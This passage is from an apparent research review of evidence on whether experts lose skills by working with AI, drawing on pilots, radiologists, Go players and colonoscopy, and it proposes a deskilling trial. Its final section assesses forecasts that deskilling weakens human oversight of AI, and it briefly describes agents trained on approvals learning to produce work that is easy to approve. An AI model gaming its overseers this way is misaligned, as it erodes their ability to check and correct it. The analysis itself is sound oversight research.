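No randomised trial appears to have assigned practising experts to do their usual work with or without AI for a period and then tested both groups without it. Several come close, including one described by Chalkidis and Søgaard in which almost 1,000 experienced consultants from the Boston Consulting Group did data science, which was new to them. Consultants with AI did better while they had it, but according to Shen and Tamkin's summary, the improvement did not last once the AI was removed. This means the consultants had not learned data science from the AI, but it doesn't show whether the skills they already had declined.

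Trials with doctors usually measure how AI affects their performance while they are using it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised crossover study of 101 fully qualified American physicians, who gave better advice on patient cases when they could use AI. In a crossover study, the same people work under each condition, so no group works without AI throughout. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), physicians diagnosed each case themselves before getting help, and took no separate test after the help ended.

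FutureEd describes a trial in Turkey with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, but its reported outcome was pupil engagement, not how well the teachers worked without AI. In a review of clinical reasoning, Sánchez found no randomised trial of skill after AI exposure.

Studies of longer exposure are also rare. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that existing studies mainly measure immediate performance and short-term retention, and do not establish a lasting decline after AI is removed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items just after using AI fell from week to week. But this was a change over time, so it has the same weaknesses as the Polish comparison.

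### What carries over from novices to experts

The size of these effects does not carry over to experts, because the likely causes are different. A programmer who has never seen Trio has almost everything to learn about it in 35 minutes, so letting the AI write the code wastes most of that opportunity. The Polish endoscopists were so experienced that they would have missed very little new learning by using AI for a few dozen colonoscopies. If AI harms their skill, it probably does so through disuse, which takes far longer than an experimental session. A 15-minute experiment that found no loss among endoscopists would therefore not be very reassuring, and a loss among novices is not strong evidence that AI deskills experts.

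The benefits to beginners are equally hard to generalise to experts. A beginner can learn what a cancerous nodule looks like from marks on a CT scan, but a senior radiologist already knows this. An expert might still learn something from the marks about unusual cases.

Performance with AI is a poor guide to performance without it, and this conclusion does apply to experts. Students with the tutor version of the chatbot solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group, yet did no better on the test. In the logic puzzles, predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A hospital can't infer from a high ADR with CADe on what its doctors would find with it off, whether or not their skill has changed.

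The programming result also applies to experienced people who are learning an unfamiliar tool. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The control group did better at every level of experience, although the samples at each level are small. An endoscopist who relies on AI while learning to recognise a kind of lesion they have rarely seen could also learn less.

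The experiments by Liu and colleagues also make it more plausible that people who are good at a task try less hard just after losing AI. Among participants who had answered all three pretest questions correctly, AI users solved 78% of the final problems, compared with 85% for the control group (p = 0.03). These people already knew how to do simple fractions, so the gap is unlikely to come only from a failure to learn the basics. The AI users may have tried less hard, or just had less warm-up on the harder problems, and either could also lower detection on the Polish doctors' days without AI. But the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed, whereas a doctor who used CADe the day before has since slept and started on a new patient. The researchers do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

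## Experts with years of exposure: pilots, mammogram readers and Go players

Three groups of experts have had automation or AI for far longer than any of these experiments lasted. Airline pilots have flown highly automated aircraft since the 1980s. In the 2000s, American radiologists read millions of mammograms with an older kind of detection software, and since about 2016 professional Go players have been able to learn from programs stronger than any human. Studies of these groups cover the right people over the right length of time, but the researchers did not decide who used the automation, so most of the objections to the Polish study apply here too.

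### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

In a modern airliner the autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot where to steer, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Pilots who switch off the autopilot and flight director have to work from the basic instruments, which they call flying on raw data.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from a short-haul airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had flown highly automated aircraft for about 3,600 hours on average. Each pilot flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and all three aids off, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. Examiners judged 22% of the pilots noticeably weaker than the rest, though still tolerable.

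The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the previous month, and some had flown none. Those with more recent practice held a steadier airspeed on the approach. The correlation between practice and variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed control. A standard calculation gives a confidence interval of about −0.16 to −0.65 for the correlation, so the link could be weak or strong.

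Ebbatson concludes that recent practice matters more than long experience of flying by hand, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 measures of flying, apparently out of 74, while career-long experience of less automated aircraft was related to only six. But the p-values come from different tests. A correlation of −0.38 has a p-value of 0.010 in the table for career experience and 0.005 in the table for recent practice, so the second table must use a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. With a two-sided test for both, recent practice is significantly related to five measures and career experience to six, and chance alone would produce about four for each.

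The direction of cause is also unclear, because pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand. Some described the choice to Ebbatson as a "catch 22", since they risk straying outside the airline's limits if they switch off the automation, but their skills may decay if they leave it on. Pilots who already fly well by hand run less risk when they switch it off, so they may do it more often.

Ebbatson suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who land far less often. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, which reduced the risk of testing only pilots confident enough to volunteer. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further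 from the approach path than their licence allows. A difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The captains' average deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers', a difference that would hardly ever occur by chance.

The captains were also 20 years older. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, dealt with part of this problem by testing 126 pilots in four groups:

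| Pilots | Number | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings flown in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

All the pilots flew a ten-minute raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else, and age and rank had only minor effects. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports that in the most demanding part of the approach, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 "dots" to one side of the ideal path, and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. A dot is a unit on the pilot's display, and the licensing limit is one dot. The gap, calculated from the published averages, is more than one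 standard deviation, which is large, but the typical long-haul pilot was still well within the limit.

But the long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340, and the short-haul pilots a simulated A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the A340 is more than four times as heavy and approaches the runway faster. Haslbeck and colleagues assume pilots can fly both with similar precision, but acknowledge that the aircraft type may have affected the comparison. Nobody tested the long-haul pilots before they moved to long-haul flying.

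Another problem with using this result as evidence about automation is that both groups flew highly automated aircraft. The main difference in their practice was that short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month and long-haul pilots two or three. The result therefore shows what may happen to people who do a task less often, whatever the reason. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette is closer to the question because it compared pilots used to different degrees of automation. According to a summary by Haslbeck and colleagues, those used to more automation strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand.

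Both sides of the colonoscopy dispute appeal to aviation. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about the Polish study, cite *Flying the Needles* for the claim that "excessive automation" has diminished pilots' manual skills, although that study did not compare pilots with more and less automation. Van de Sande and colleagues mention the autopilot as an example of skill reallocation that people have learned to trust, but the pilot studies give little support for that trust. Long-haul pilots are also a poor guide to how much skill an endoscopist would lose by using CADe every day, because the endoscopist still does as many colonoscopies as before.

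### Hand-eye skills and thinking skills

Flying by hand also involves tracking the aircraft's position, remembering what comes next and noticing when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these skills separately. Their sixteen volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. They spent about five hours in a simulator at a NASA research centre.

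The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. While descending towards the airport, they missed 5 of 144 targets for course, speed and altitude on autopilot, and 13 of 144 when flying by hand on raw instrument data. The researchers found no significant effect of automation in this phase, but with only 16 pilots they could easily have failed to detect a moderate one. The pilots did worse when they had to abandon a landing while steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, missing 12 of 32 speed targets.

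The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it onto each new leg of the route. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, three went below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. They had lost track of where they were in the procedure. They had not simply forgotten how to use the older radio equipment, since nearly all of them could still tune it and fly to a radio station.

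The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

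This contrast fits a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and then retested them. Well-learned hand-eye skills held up, but memory for procedures and other thinking skills had declined significantly. Because the study measured pilots before and after the break, it is better evidence of a loss than the NASA study, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether.

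Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots and no comparison group. They measured the pilots' current performance and inferred a loss because all of them reported thorough early training in navigation and none had recently practised it without the computer. The thinking tasks may also have been harder to begin with, since even a pilot who practised every week might struggle when every airspeed indicator is wrong.

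The long-haul results are consistent with the finding that hand-eye skills last. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. A pilot can be noticeably less precise after months with little practice and still make few errors that large. Lack of practice seems to make hand-eye skills rusty but may cause thinking skills to fail outright.

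One result suggests people can protect their thinking skills by following what the automation does. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. But people whose minds wander may make more errors with or without automation. The estimate is also imprecise: with 16 pilots, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

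Someone who hands a whole task to an AI system and checks the result is in a similar position to a pilot supervising the flight computer. If the pattern seen in pilots holds here, that person will lose the ability to plan the task and diagnose problems sooner than the ability to carry out familiar steps. Colonoscopy is harder to compare with flying because it mixes different kinds of skill. Handling the camera takes hand-eye coordination and scanning the bowel lining resembles scanning instruments, but recognising a flat lesion takes judgement. Studies of pilots give no clear prediction for a doctor whose tool takes over only part of the search.

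### How quickly skills return

Employers have long had to maintain skills that people rarely use. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, gives the example of soldiers who must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. But there is little direct evidence on how fast experts regain their skills after years of using automation. Ebbatson, Casner's team and Haslbeck's team all tested pilots, but none of them gave the pilots extra practice and then tested them again.

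Hand-flying over a month was linked to steadier airspeed. If the practice caused the better flying, a few approaches flown by hand might restore some precision within weeks. The three radiologists who reread their old chest scans provide a more direct estimate of how long recovery takes, since their reporting of nodules had recovered after three months without AI. That study didn't check their accuracy, and it concerns visual search, not planning or diagnosing faults.

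Practice may also fail to help if it covers the wrong things. Seven of the 16 pilots in the NASA simulator had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for new ones.

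It also matters whether experts know they need practice. Macnamara and colleagues argued that people who work with AI may not notice their skills fading, but 77% of the pilots in Ebbatson's sample believed that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. Pilots may still underestimate the decline. Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, describes a study of 30 American airline pilots who rated their own instrument flying and then flew manoeuvres in a simulator without a briefing. They flew worse than their ratings had suggested.

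### Mammograms with and without older software

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for using the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of the screening mammograms Medicare covered. Many radiologists therefore worked with detection software for years, long before CADe reached colonoscopy.

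Five American registries recorded how 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009, and which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within about a year. The radiologists caught 85.3% of the cancers with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A more informative comparison uses the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it, and the adjusted odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). They did not raise noticeably fewer false alarms with the software.

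This is evidence of automation bias, not deskilling, because the radiologists did worse while using the software. The old programs failed to mark some visible cancers, and an earlier reading experiment had found that radiologists were less likely to call such lesions abnormal when the software left them unmarked.

The figures also give a rough indication that heavy use did not damage unaided reading. The typical radiologist among the 107 used the software for 93% of mammograms. Without it, the group caught 89.6% of cancers, compared with 87.3% for all unaided readings, which include those of 82 radiologists who never used the software. If heavy use had greatly reduced their skill, we would expect the 107 to do worse unaided than the 82. However, the intervals around the two figures overlap, and the groups worked at different sites with different patients. The software may also have been on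 for the more difficult mammograms, which would exaggerate the gap in the within-radiologist comparison.

The published analysis did not compare each radiologist's unaided readings from early and late in their years with the software. Excluding the first year of software-assisted readings did not change the results, so unfamiliarity with the software does not explain why it failed to help.

The old software is also a poor stand-in for current AI. Even on the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, it would have produced between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer it helped find. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of its marks, which gave them constant practice in judging images for themselves. Newer AI can improve radiologists' accuracy, as it did in the 2025 experiment with 12 radiologists, so they have more reason to depend on it. The lack of an obvious loss of skill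 with the old software is therefore only weak evidence that newer AI won't cause one.

### Go players who study with superhuman programs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Similar programs later became available for anyone to study with.

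In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To estimate the quality of each decision, they had a superhuman program generate 58 billion game patterns that could have arisen from other moves. The professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made before, and the improvement was associated with this novelty.

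Professionals play their tournament games without a program's help, so this is a measure of unaided performance. It shows that experts can spend years with an AI far better than themselves and still improve. But it is a before-and-after comparison, because superhuman programs became available to the whole profession within a short time and left no unexposed group. The long record makes a brief disruption an unlikely explanation, but other changes, such as a new generation of players, could have contributed. Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

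Because a program scored the moves, a player who memorised the openings it rates highest would score higher without necessarily understanding the game better. Those moves would still be better if the program's estimates are right, but the player may do no better in an unfamiliar position, where skill matters most.

The Go result is often the best counterexample to the idea that AI makes experts worse, but it does not show that delegating work to AI is harmless. A professional who studies with a program still chooses every move in every tournament game, so the program adds to the player's practice without replacing any of it. In a paper that Wladawsky-Berger (2022) discusses, Choi, Kim and colleagues point out that AI can provide "high-quality predictions at relatively low cost". A Go player can use those predictions as feedback after a game, to find out which moves were mistakes and what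 would have been better.

An endoscopist gets much less of this from CADe. The software marks a polyp while the doctor is still searching, sometimes before the doctor has had a chance to find it alone, and on days without AI nobody tells the doctor which polyps they missed. The difference resembles the one between the chatbot that gave hints and the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school. The similarity is suggestive at most, because the Go players are experts and the students were beginners, but it fits the explanation that skill depends on whether people keep making the decisions themselves.

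Doctors could use CADe more like Go players use their programs, by completing a colonoscopy alone and then reviewing the recording with the software to learn what they missed. But hospitals mainly buy CADe to find polyps during the examination, when the doctor can still remove them. If the software found a polyp afterwards, the patient would need a second colonoscopy to have it removed.

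## What a study that could settle the question would need

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for many months, then test both groups without AI. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues call colonoscopy an ideal model for this research because it has robust outcome measures that matter to patients.

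### Who gets the AI

The trial should randomise endoscopists, not patients or days, because any deskilling would happen to the doctor. The endoscopy system could switch CADe on or off according to which doctor has logged in. Whoever books the appointments should not know which doctors have CADe, or they may send those doctors the higher-risk patients.

Doctors who work in the same centre may watch each other's screens, so some of the comparison group could be exposed to CADe anyway. Randomising whole centres avoids this, but each centre then counts as a single observation. The starting rates of the four Polish centres imply that centres differ about as much as Norwegian doctors do. On that rough evidence, the trial would need nearly as many centres as it would otherwise need doctors.

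The comparison group must go without AI until the last measurement. Liu and colleagues kept such a group in their experiments, but only for minutes. Members of the comparison group should also be new to CADe, a point Zhou raised about earlier trials. Such people become harder to find as more hospitals buy the software. Many observational studies have found no benefit from CADe, so a trial that withholds it for this long can be justified, even if it might seem unfair to patients.

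Hospitals that intend to give everyone CADe can still randomise when each doctor or centre gets it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. With many start dates, that group shrinks steadily, and the doctors who have started differ in how long they have used the AI. Two start dates 18 months apart would be simpler, and would fit this timetable:

| Stage | AI group | Comparison group | Main measurements |
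|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 12 months | No AI | No AI | ADR, first video test |
| Exposure, 12 months | CADe on for every colonoscopy | No AI | Video tests after 3 and 12 months, test with planted AI errors |
| First month after withdrawal | No AI | No AI | ADR (the main comparison) |
| Months 2 to 6 after withdrawal | No AI | No AI | ADR month by month, last video test |

The comparison group accounts for seasonal variation, which Sánchez lists as a possible explanation of the Polish result. A baseline covering every season also lets researchers check whether the two groups' detection rates were moving in parallel before the AI was introduced.

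A third group that alternated between days with and without CADe, as the Polish doctors did, would show whether the schedule explains the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. It would also make the trial 50% larger.

### What to measure

The main outcome would be the adenoma detection rate without AI. Researchers should record the reason for every examination, which the Polish clinics often did not do. They also need reliable inspection times. The Norwegian registry recorded withdrawal time in whole minutes and included any time spent removing polyps, so Pedersen and colleagues could use it only for patients who had nothing removed or sampled. Researchers could include all patients by timing withdrawal from the video and subtracting the time spent removing polyps.

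The system should also log when CADe is running. In Norway, the endoscopists had to turn it on themselves. Most turned it on when they began to withdraw the camera, but two said they had it on throughout the examination.

At each stage, both groups should also watch recorded colonoscopies without AI and mark any polyps. A doctor who sees the same videos four times will remember some of them, so the researchers need several equally difficult sets, shown in random order. Doctors could predict their scores beforehand, as participants did in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. If the AI group's scores fell but its predictions did not, those doctors would have lost skill without noticing.

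The study should keep individual scores confidential. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that clinicians may hide their doubts if a record of their reasoning could later be used to judge them. Endoscopists who expect their employer to see the results might prepare for the test, and their scores would be a poor measure of how they perform on an ordinary working day.

Another set of videos should include planted AI errors, such as a polyp the software leaves unmarked. A trial summarised by NEJM Clinician used this method with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were either error-free or deliberately flawed. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases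 with flawed suggestions and 90.5% of those with error-free ones.

That trial measured automation bias, because it randomised the errors. If endoscopists work for a year with or without CADe and both groups then see the same errors, the difference between their scores shows whether long use makes doctors worse at catching the software's mistakes. The group without CADe would need a short introduction to the software before the test, so that unfamiliarity does not lower its scores.

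The recovery phase also needs the comparison group. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 41.2% of the participants who had succeeded with a language model's help completed a new project without one after a two-week break. This percentage is hard to interpret because it excludes everyone who failed the first time. In a deskilling trial, all the doctors should take every test, however well they did on the previous one.

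### Deciding in advance what would count as deskilling

Researchers should preregister the trial before anyone gets the AI. Maier and colleagues publicly recorded their hypotheses, design, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting data. For colonoscopy, the plan should also specify the main outcome as the unaided adenoma detection rate in the first month after the AI is withdrawn.

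The plan should also state the smallest fall in ADR that would matter in practice. Three percentage points is a reasonable choice. If the association that Jain and colleagues describe between ADR and interval cancer is causal, a three-point fall would mean roughly 9% more interval cancers among patients examined without AI.

With that threshold, the trial could rule out meaningful deskilling as well as detect it. A confidence interval that excludes a three-point fall would show that any deskilling is too small to matter much. If the interval includes both zero and a three-point fall, the result is inconclusive. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is inconclusive by this standard, since it was compatible with a fall of about five points.

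### How many doctors the trial needs

The usual formula for the number of examinations in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 colonoscopies per group. Detecting a three-point fall, to 25.4%, requires about 3,400, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

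To allow for clustering by doctor, researchers multiply these numbers by a design factor:

design factor = 1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ

Here *k* is the number of examinations per doctor, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. The detection rates of the 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used CADe give a ρ of about 0.027. With 40 examinations per doctor, the design factor is about 2. This doubles the number of colonoscopies needed per group, to about 1,640 to detect a six-point fall and about 6,800 to detect a three-point fall.

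| Colonoscopies per doctor | Doctors per group, six-point fall | Colonoscopies per group, six-point fall | Doctors per group, three-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 1,260 | 260 |
| 40 | 43 | 1,720 | 176 |
| 100 | 31 | 3,100 | 126 |
| 200 | 27 | 5,400 | 110 |

Going from 100 to 200 colonoscopies per doctor adds 2,300 examinations to each group but reduces the number of doctors needed in each by only four. More examinations make the estimate of each doctor's rate more precise, but they don't reduce the chance that one group happened to get better doctors. By this calculation, a trial with fewer than 23 doctors per group could never reach 80% power to detect a six-point fall, however many patients each doctor examined.

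Recruiting more doctors also makes the measurement faster, because each doctor has to do fewer colonoscopies. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists appear to have done roughly 40 a month in the first phase. At that rate, a trial that needed 200 from each doctor after the AI was withdrawn would take five months. By then a temporary loss might have disappeared, just as the radiologists' reporting of lung nodules recovered within three months.

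The baseline year reduces the number of doctors the trial needs, because researchers can compare each doctor with their own earlier rate. Suppose each doctor does 400 colonoscopies during the baseline and 40 after the AI is withdrawn, and doctors' true rates in the two periods have a correlation of 0.8. The trial then needs about 30 doctors per group to detect a fall of six percentage points, and about 120 to detect a fall of three. It would need more if AI affected some doctors much more than others.

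Video tests need far fewer doctors than measuring ADR in the clinic, because every doctor sees the same polyps. If the fall in the Polish study came entirely from lost ability, a doctor's chance of spotting each adenoma would have dropped from, say, 74% to 56%. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a video test could detect a drop of that size with fewer than ten doctors per group, and the equivalent of a three-point fall in ADR with about 28. A trial with 30 doctors per group could therefore detect a fairly small loss of recognition on video, but only a large fall in ADR in the clinic.

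### Carry-over in crossover trials

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would spend one period with AI and one without, in random order. This design needs fewer doctors than a trial that compares separate groups, but it assumes that the effect of the first period has worn off before researchers measure the second. Deskilling remains after the AI is switched off, so it may break that assumption.

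Suppose AI lowers doctors' unaided ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, and half of the loss remains at the end of a later period without AI. Doctors who start with AI have an unaided ADR of 22.4% after the AI period and 25.4% after the period without it, a difference of three points. For doctors who start without AI, the rates are 28.4% and then 22.4%, a difference of six points. The usual crossover analysis averages these differences, giving 4.5 points. If the loss were permanent, the estimate would be three points, half of the true effect.

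A break between the periods, called a washout, solves the problem only if it is long enough for doctors to recover any lost skill, and nobody knows how long that takes. The first period is still useful as an ordinary randomised comparison between exposed and unexposed doctors, because nothing has carried over into it. The second period can then show whether the doctors who started with AI improve once it is gone, although by then no unexposed group remains to compare them with.

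A crossover with short periods, such as a day or a month, is worse for this purpose because experts do nearly all their unaided work after some exposure to the AI, as they did in the Japanese hospital's parallel rooms.

### Radiology and software

The design is easier to use in radiology, because hospitals keep the images and can show AI output to some radiologists and not others. Cancers are rare in screening, so the main outcome should be measured on a test set with known diagnoses and a high share of cancers. Researchers already use fixed sets of images to study AI assistance. In one study registered with ISRCTN, a trial registry, clinicians interpret a set of wrist X-rays alone, then revise their answers after seeing the AI's. In another ISRCTN entry, 18 clinicians from six specialties read the same images without AI and, after a washout period, with it. A deskilling trial would repeat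 the unaided reading after a year in which only half of the readers had used AI.

In software, few professional developers would agree to go a year without AI, and some who agreed would use it anyway, as many did in the pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin. It may be more realistic to randomise how often developers work without AI, for instance one day a week or never. That would show whether regular practice without AI preserves skill, but would not measure AI's full effect on skill.

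The tests should cover more than writing code, because coding agents now do much of that. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants used a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Then, without AI, they improved a plan and evaluated a finished analysis. A long trial could use tasks like these at each stage and plant faults in the analysis. The 2026 study tested people right after a single task, so it can't show a lasting change.

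### Trials under way

No trial of this kind appears to be registered. The closest is SAMURAI-Fracture, which tests software that marks possible fractures on X-rays in English emergency departments and minor injuries units. ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026) describes three clusters of hospitals and a target of 45,000 patients. Each cluster switches the AI on or off every month for six months, starting with a randomly chosen condition. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026) published the protocol in August, in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*.

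The trial's main outcome is unnecessary healthcare visits caused by wrong diagnoses, and its registered outcomes do not include lasting skill. Clusters that start with the AI off have one month before they first use it, so researchers could compare fractures missed in that month with fractures missed in later AI-off months. But every cluster has used the AI by the end of the second month, and there are only three clusters.

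SAMURAI-Fracture is part of a programme called SAMURAI-Pro, which will test several AI tools in English hospitals until December 2028. According to ISRCTN's *Prospective clinical evaluation of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2026), the programme's outcomes are the AI's accuracy, its effect on services, and the views of staff and patients. Sub-studies can differ in whether and how they randomise, so a future one could randomise clinicians and add a test of how well they read images without AI.

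England's EDITH trial of AI in breast screening could also include such a test. AuntMinnieEurope's *Major AI breast cancer trial set to begin in England* reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and could reduce the number of specialists who read each mammogram from two to one. With one reader, no second specialist would catch what the first misses, so it would be worth testing the readers without AI before the change and again a year later.

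## What the evidence licenses for forecasts of human oversight

Many plans for using AI safely depend on oversight capacity, which is people's ability to notice when an AI system is wrong and correct it or take over. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can spot anomalies, resist automation bias and override the output. If experts lose skill by working with AI, these plans could fail when someone has to step in. Several recent publications warn of this, and some cite the Polish study.

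### Who makes the forecast

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give the most direct version of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They expect people to keep approving plans they have not properly reviewed, and they think training could make this worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired overseer who approves anything that reads well teaches the agent to produce work that is easy to approve.

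Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish paper as evidence of both lost skill and reduced vigilance. But the Polish researchers did not measure vigilance, and the doctors they studied were using a detection tool, not supervising an agent. The rest of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from older research on automation, experiments on over-reliance, and software developers' accounts of losing concentration.

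*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. The review, whose advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries, states that after three months "clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI assistance had dropped by 6%". The "6%" should be six percentage points, or 21% of the starting rate, and the word "ability" attributes the whole fall to a change in the doctors. The review does call for more studies. It says some researchers expect weaker decision-making to "impair humans' ability to oversee AI systems in critical sectors", but describes such wider effects as "highly speculative".

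*Brainrot* calls deskilling an overlooked AI risk. It focuses on harm to people's own minds and welfare and makes no forecast about oversight. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who wrote the paper, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling. They acknowledge that most of the studies they rely on are surveys of people's own impressions at a single point in time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

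Some warnings cite no data. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant describes "a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" as societies delegate more decisions. That is one person's opinion, and the survey's size does not make it stronger evidence.

Doctors who write about the Polish study mostly ask for safeguards. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only if teams can recognise when automation misleads them and act on it. They want hospitals to maintain both vigilance without AI and sound judgement with it. According to Levartovsky and Kopylov, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy is among the medical societies developing guidelines for training doctors who will work with AI, though the guidelines have little evidence to build on.

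### What the forecast assumes

A fall in unaided detection leads to weaker oversight only if several other things are also true:

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Experts lose unaided skill | Some: a fall in Poland, but none detected among experienced doctors in Japan or Norway |
| The loss lasts or grows | Weak: radiologists' reporting of lung nodules recovered within three months of working without AI |
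| Oversight uses the skill they lost | Plausible for some errors, but untested |
| Nothing restores the skill | Doubtful where employers provide practice |
| Oversight depends on individuals | Often true of a doctor working alone, less so where colleagues or automated tests check the work |

If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. The steps are not independent, and each can be partly true. Still, moderate doubts about every step should add up to serious doubts about a forecast that needs all of them.

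### Finding polyps and catching the software's errors

The least studied assumption is that a doctor who finds fewer polyps with the AI off will also catch fewer of its errors with it on. The two skills overlap, because when CADe fails to mark a polyp, the doctor has to find it by eye, as they would without AI. However, the doctor also knows that the software is checking the same picture, and may take the absence of a mark as a sign that the lining is clear. CADe can also mark normal lining by mistake. To catch that error, the doctor only has to judge a spot that CADe has marked, so someone could become worse at searching and remain just as good at dismissing false marks.

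None of the clinical deskilling studies measured how well doctors caught the AI's errors. The Polish clinics' detection rate on AI days, 25.3%, combines polyps that the software marked with polyps that only the doctor noticed. To separate them, researchers would need recordings of the examinations, a log of the software's marks and a panel of specialists to look for polyps the software missed. They would then need to compare how well doctors caught the software's errors before and after months of using it.

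Studies of automation bias have measured how well people catch errors, but have not tested whether using AI makes them worse at it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This helps explain why people leave errors uncorrected, but it does not show whether they would have caught more before they started using AI.

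*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also became less confident that they could prove the answers to harder problems were correct.

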